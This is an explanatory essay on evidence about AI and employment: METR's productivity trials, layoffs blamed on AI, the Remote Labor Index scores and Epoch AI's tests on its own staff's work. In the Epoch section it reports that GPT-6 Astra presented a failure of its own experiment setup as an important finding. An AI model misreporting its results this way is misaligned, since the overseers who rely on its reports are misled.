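METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, had already run a better test of whether AI helps experienced programmers. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The video doesn't seem to have cited this result, since Summify's summary mentions neither METR nor a trial. The result would have supported the sceptical side, although the participants were experts working on code they knew well, and vibe coding appeals most to people who can't program.

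The slowdown finding is now out of date. In an update, METR (2026) described a second experiment, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial finished tasks in an estimated 18% less time, and the 47 newcomers in an estimated 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, so these results alone don't prove a speed-up.

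METR thought the true effect was probably larger. Many developers refused to join because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. The experiment therefore missed the people and tasks that AI helped most. Some developers also worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made their hours hard to record. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding up developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were only weak evidence of how much. The coding tools have improved since then.

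### Layoffs blamed on AI in 2026

Employers still blamed AI for far more job cuts in 2026 than in 2025. The figures usually come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which helps laid-off workers find jobs and counts the cuts American employers announce. *‘AI-washing’ and ‘forever layoffs’* (Zillman, 2026) reports that employers cited AI for 55,000 of the 1.2 million cuts the firm counted in 2025, or 4.5%. From January to November 2026, they cited it for 142,393 cuts, or 21% of the total, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), from the Chinese financial site CFi.CN.

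AI's share jumped partly because other cuts fell. Total cuts were down 41% from the same months of 2025, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, the layoffs attributed to AI in 2026 would have been about 12% of it.

The count also varies widely over the year. *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026), from the non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), reports over 100,000 for the first half. The next four months together added at most about 21,000, but November alone added 20,992, or 28% of the month's 75,321 cuts (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). A few large employers can evidently change the total a lot. The technology companies Block, Snap and Atlassian cited AI for large layoffs during the year. Later the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble said it would use automation to cut its product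 supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Challenger counts plans when employers announce them, so some of the jobs in its totals may not disappear for years.

Some people suspect employers of AI washing, which means blaming AI for job cuts that have other causes. This can be hard to identify, as in Amazon's case. In June 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff to expect a smaller corporate workforce because of efficiency gains from AI. Amazon announced 14,000 cuts that October and 16,000 more in January 2026, but Jassy attributed the first round to culture and too many layers of management. The company was also planning to spend more than $200 billion in 2026, much of it on data centres for AI. Some of these people may therefore have lost their jobs because Amazon wanted to spend the money on AI, even if AI didn't take over their tasks.

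Fortune (2026) reports broader evidence of AI washing from the research firm Gartner. Companies with high returns from AI had cut staff at nearly the same rate as companies with low or negative returns. If AI were taking over the work of the people who left, the companies where it worked best should have cut more. The highest returns went to companies that used AI to make their workers more productive. The wider economy doesn't show mass replacement either. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) puts unemployment at 4% that month, although a low national rate can hide losses in particular occupations.

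AI washing is unlikely to explain all of the increase. CFi.CN mentions research in which large companies laid off a relatively high share of staff after adopting AI, and early-career workers were affected most. Some employers also have a reason to play down AI's role, and the executives in the MIT report were reluctant to disclose how many people they had cut because of it. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that counts the layoffs, noted that the companies citing AI in November included consumer goods makers and insurers, which tied it to long-term plans for how they would do the work. Such companies have less to gain than a software firm from looking advanced.

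Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) relays a sensible test from Challenger and the labour-data firm Lightcast, namely whether an employer's plan names the work that AI will change. The Commonwealth Bank's plan passed this test. It named the team, the tool and the fall in calls that the tool had supposedly already caused, so the people answering the phones could contradict the bank.

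## The February 2026 video on AI failing at 96% of jobs, and what followed

Altraide released his next video on AI and employment, "AI Fails at 96% of Jobs (New Study)", on 13 February 2026. It drew on a comparison of AI's work with a person's on the same projects, evidence that the video on regretted layoffs had lacked. Its description, part of which survives in a repost under the same title, mentions the praise for AI as one of the century's most transformative technologies and adds, "That may be so, but just not yet."

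The study is the Remote Labor Index (RLI), which tests AI agents on freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety built it with Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers. The results support "not yet" for the AI of early 2026, but they are much weaker evidence about jobs than the video's title suggests.

### How the Remote Labor Index works

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, built the test mostly from work people had already done for clients. They hired experienced freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and paid them an average of $41 for each sample of past work. After adding projects from elsewhere and discarding unsuitable ones, they had 240, which had taken people more than 6,000 hours in total and were worth over $140,000. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but the averages were higher, at about 29 hours and $630, because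 some projects were much larger.

An AI agent gets the brief and input files for a project and has to deliver finished work. In one project, it has to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of the model from photographs, which took a freelancer 60 hours. Three people then compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the majority finds the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

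The judges agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but judges will mostly agree when almost every project is a clear failure, even if they differ on the hard cases. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI's work improves.

The freelancer's version is also a high standard. People who sell a sample of their work presumably pick a good one, and the researchers didn't ask a second freelancer to attempt the same brief, so nobody knows how often another professional would have matched the first. But many of the AI's submissions fell far short. Some videos lasted 8 seconds when the brief asked for 8 minutes. The judges found poor quality in 45.6% of the AI's submissions, missing or incomplete parts in 35.7%, and corrupt or unusable files in 17.6%. In 14.8%, the parts didn't match, such as a house that looked different from one view to the next.

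The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, such as local photography, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. They also left out work that involves talking to the client, such as tutoring; teamwork, such as project management; and anything their web-based viewer couldn't easily display, such as back-end programming, which builds the parts of software that users don't see.

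Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review from the research group Epoch AI, note that the test is skewed towards multimedia because judges must be able to see or hear the output. It contains a lot of video, design and 3D modelling, and relatively little of the programming and office work central to the argument about graduates.

### Nine projects out of 240

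Manus was the best agent in the first results, from October 2025, with an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects. Most of these were small, and together they were worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%.

The 96% in the title of Altraide's video comes from a later result. According to Summify's *AI Fails at 96% of Jobs (New Study)*, the video named Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as the best model, with a success rate of 3.75%, or nine projects out of 240. According to the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the newer Opus 4.6 completed ten of the 240 projects, which also rounds to a 96% failure rate.

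Each of the 240 projects is worth about 0.4 percentage points, so with scores this low, the order of the early models means little. If the projects were a random sample of similar work, nine successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 2% to 7%. Even at 7%, clients who gave such projects to AI would nearly always have been disappointed.

The title is accurate if "job" means a single commission, as it does among freelancers, but many viewers will take it to mean that AI can't do 96% of occupations, which nobody tested. A project is closer to a task than to an occupation, and AI can have a low automation rate while still saving a lot of time on parts of a job. Suppose AI fails all 240 projects but does enough of each that a freelancer can finish it in half the usual time. The automation rate would be 0%, but the work would take 3,000 hours instead of 6,000. Unless clients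 commissioned more work, freelancers would lose half their paid hours.

The score can also overstate what AI can do. A designer has to find clients, work out what they want and deal with their complaints, all of which the test leaves out. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with a perfect score might still do worse than people at the kinds of work they excluded.

Failure rates also varied widely between kinds of freelance work. Most of the early successes were in making sound effects, separating vocals from a backing track, designing logos and advertisements, writing reports and producing interactive charts. Several of these are close to the cheap commercial work that Altraide described as exposed in his 2024 music video. Someone who makes logos for small businesses therefore has more reason to worry than someone who animates earbuds.

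Altraide could have based a very different video on another test. On the day he released his video, Brand and Burnham published their comparison of the RLI with two similar benchmarks. One was OpenAI's GDPval, which uses tasks from 44 occupations, mostly research and writing, that take a professional about a day. Judges rated GPT-5.2 Pro's work as good as a professional's or better on 74% of them. "AI Matches Humans at 74% of Jobs" would have been just as misleading a title, because GDPval's tasks include all the information needed and involve no colleagues, clients or company policies. But those tasks resemble a graduate's first office job more than the RLI's projects do.

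### Chief executives, rehiring and the limits of language models

The rest of the video's evidence is less direct. According to Summify, the video cited a finding by the accounting firm PwC that many chief executives saw no immediate return on AI. Like the MIT report on pilots, the finding doesn't measure whether AI can do the work. A company that buys AI tools and keeps all its staff may see no return even if the tools work well, because it is paying for both. A company that replaces people may need a year to recover what it spent on the change.

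The video also cited a Gartner forecast that some companies would rehire after cutting staff. Some have, according to Orgvue's 2026 survey, but the forecast was easy to fulfil because it required only some companies to rehire.

Two other items concern reliability. Microsoft had said that AI was writing some of its code, and its software had problems around the same time, but that doesn't establish that the AI caused them. The US medical regulator, the FDA, had logged around 100 malfunctions involving AI, including botched surgeries. It's hard to know how alarming that is without the number of operations and the same equipment's malfunction rate before it had AI. Surgeons who use AI tools also still have their jobs, so these cases concern the dangers of AI assisting workers rather than replacing them.

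The video's argument about the future comes from Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher and long-standing critic of large language models. He holds that current designs may be near their peak, and that more data and computing power alone won't produce human-like intelligence, which requires understanding the world as well as language. If he is right, it could be a long time before AI can do the jobs it now fails at.

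But AI can replace a freelancer without human-like intelligence if it produces a logo or a floor plan that the client will accept. It can get much better at this while still lacking whatever LeCun thinks is missing. The argument would support the video's view of jobs only if AI also needed that missing understanding to finish ordinary projects, and the RLI's next results made that harder to believe.

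### The scores since February

Mazeika and colleagues designed the RLI to track progress and did not present the first score as reassuring. They argued, much as Altraide had in August 2025, that AI differs from earlier machines because it may be able to do the new jobs that displaced workers move into.

The 96% figure was out of date within five months. In July 2026, three newer models beat every earlier score, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The best of them, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, completed about four times as many projects as the model whose score gave the video its title.

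| AI agent | Automation rate | Projects completed, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

Early coverage, including the newsletter Import AI (2026), gave Fable 5 a rate of 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the judges had evaluated only 218 of its projects before the US government restricted access to the model. The difference from the later figure is too small to matter. If the projects are again treated as a random sample, 38 successes suggest a true rate between about 12% and 21%, well above the range for Opus 4.5. By July, the 96% failure rate in the video's title would have been 84%.

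Some of the improvement came from giving the agents more time and better tools. In the first round, according to Brand and Burnham, agents had an hour per project and little of the relevant software. Before testing Opus 4.5, the developers extended the time limit and installed more programs. By July an agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI to criticise its work as a demanding client would. Older models didn't have all of these advantages, so the table can't show how much of the rise is due to the models themselves. This hardly matters to a client choosing between AI and a freelancer, because the July tests used slightly modified versions of coding agents that anyone can use.

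Cost matters more, because a client who tries AI first also pays for the attempts that fail. The testers allowed up to $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other two new models, while half of the freelancers' projects had cost $200 or less. At the full $150 each, 240 attempts would cost $36,000, about a quarter of what all the human work was worth. At that cost, an agent that succeeded on 16% of projects of average value would lose the client money. This is a worst case, since most projects finished below the limit, and cheaper models would change it quickly.

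Clients also have to notice the failures. One project required a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, made from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. Only someone who opened the model would have known. The Center for AI Safety also tried an AI judge, which passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human judges did. An employer who relies on AI to check AI's work could therefore replace a designer and not discover the mistake until a builder tries to use the plans.

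In the July results, success rates did not fall as projects got longer, so the length of a project is a poor guide to whether the person doing it is at risk from AI. AI could finish some digital art and coding projects in minutes that would take a person hours, but it still couldn't reliably transcribe music, which a skilled musician does quickly.

When CAIS launched its dashboard of lost wages that month, it set the 15.8% beside the number of job cuts that employers had attributed to AI that year. Both numbers were rising, but the rise in one doesn't explain the rise in the other, because the 15.8% measures what AI can do in freelance multimedia work, while the count of job cuts depends on the reasons employers give for dismissing salaried staff.

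### Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work

In February 2026, the month of Altraide's video, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho ran a smaller test that was closer to an ordinary office job. He tried to hand over some of his own tasks to AI, and it failed at all of them. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that looked fine on the surface but had so many problems of style and accuracy that Ho would rather have rewritten it from scratch, so the partly successful attempt saved no time. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, Ho gave AI a 5% chance of writing a publishable article by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by around late 2028 or early 2029.

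Epoch later expanded this into a set of tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded AI by the standards it applies to people. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In November, Hong (2026) tested those two models' successors and four other models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six met Epoch's standard for an employee.

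The RLI gives no credit for partial success. Scored that way, the October leaders would have got 0%, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back their work on every task. Both figures are correct, but the 65% is more useful to a manager judging whether AI can help, and the 0% to one judging whether it can work unsupervised. The requirements AI met may have been the easy ones, so 65% doesn't mean it is two-thirds of the way to replacing the staff.

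The models made mistakes that a supervisor would have to catch. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported this as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 was shown many examples of Epoch's graphics but produced a chart too cluttered to read easily. The models did better at coding and data analysis, where the instructions were clear.

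Epoch also removed one task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. The published averages therefore leave out a task AI already does well enough. If Epoch keeps removing such tasks, the scores could stay low for years while AI takes over more of Epoch's work.

### Demand for freelancers, and ColdFusion's later videos

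Neither test measures whether clients are hiring fewer people. OpenAI and Upwork, the marketplace that supplied most of the RLI's projects, studied demand directly. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, published in November 2026, reports that demand was shifting between kinds of freelance work, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Both companies profit when clients spend more on such projects. Many freelancers could still have had a bad year, because bigger budgets for people who build things with AI don't help an illustrator whose commissions have stopped.

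Altraide made several more videos about AI in 2026, but judging by their titles, most were about the industry rather than employment. Summify lists "OpenAI is Suddenly in Trouble" on 21 February and "How The Internet's Favourite AI Employee Went Rogue" on 1 April, eight days before the video on the end of Sora. "The AI Industry is a Complete Mess" and "AI Keeps Pissing Off Mathematicians" came later. Only the 1 April title mentions work, and it refers to an AI used as an employee.

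None of these titles suggests a follow-up on the RLI, so viewers who remember the 96% figure may not know how quickly it fell. According to Summify, the February video did at least mention that the original study used older models and that the project's website had newer scores.
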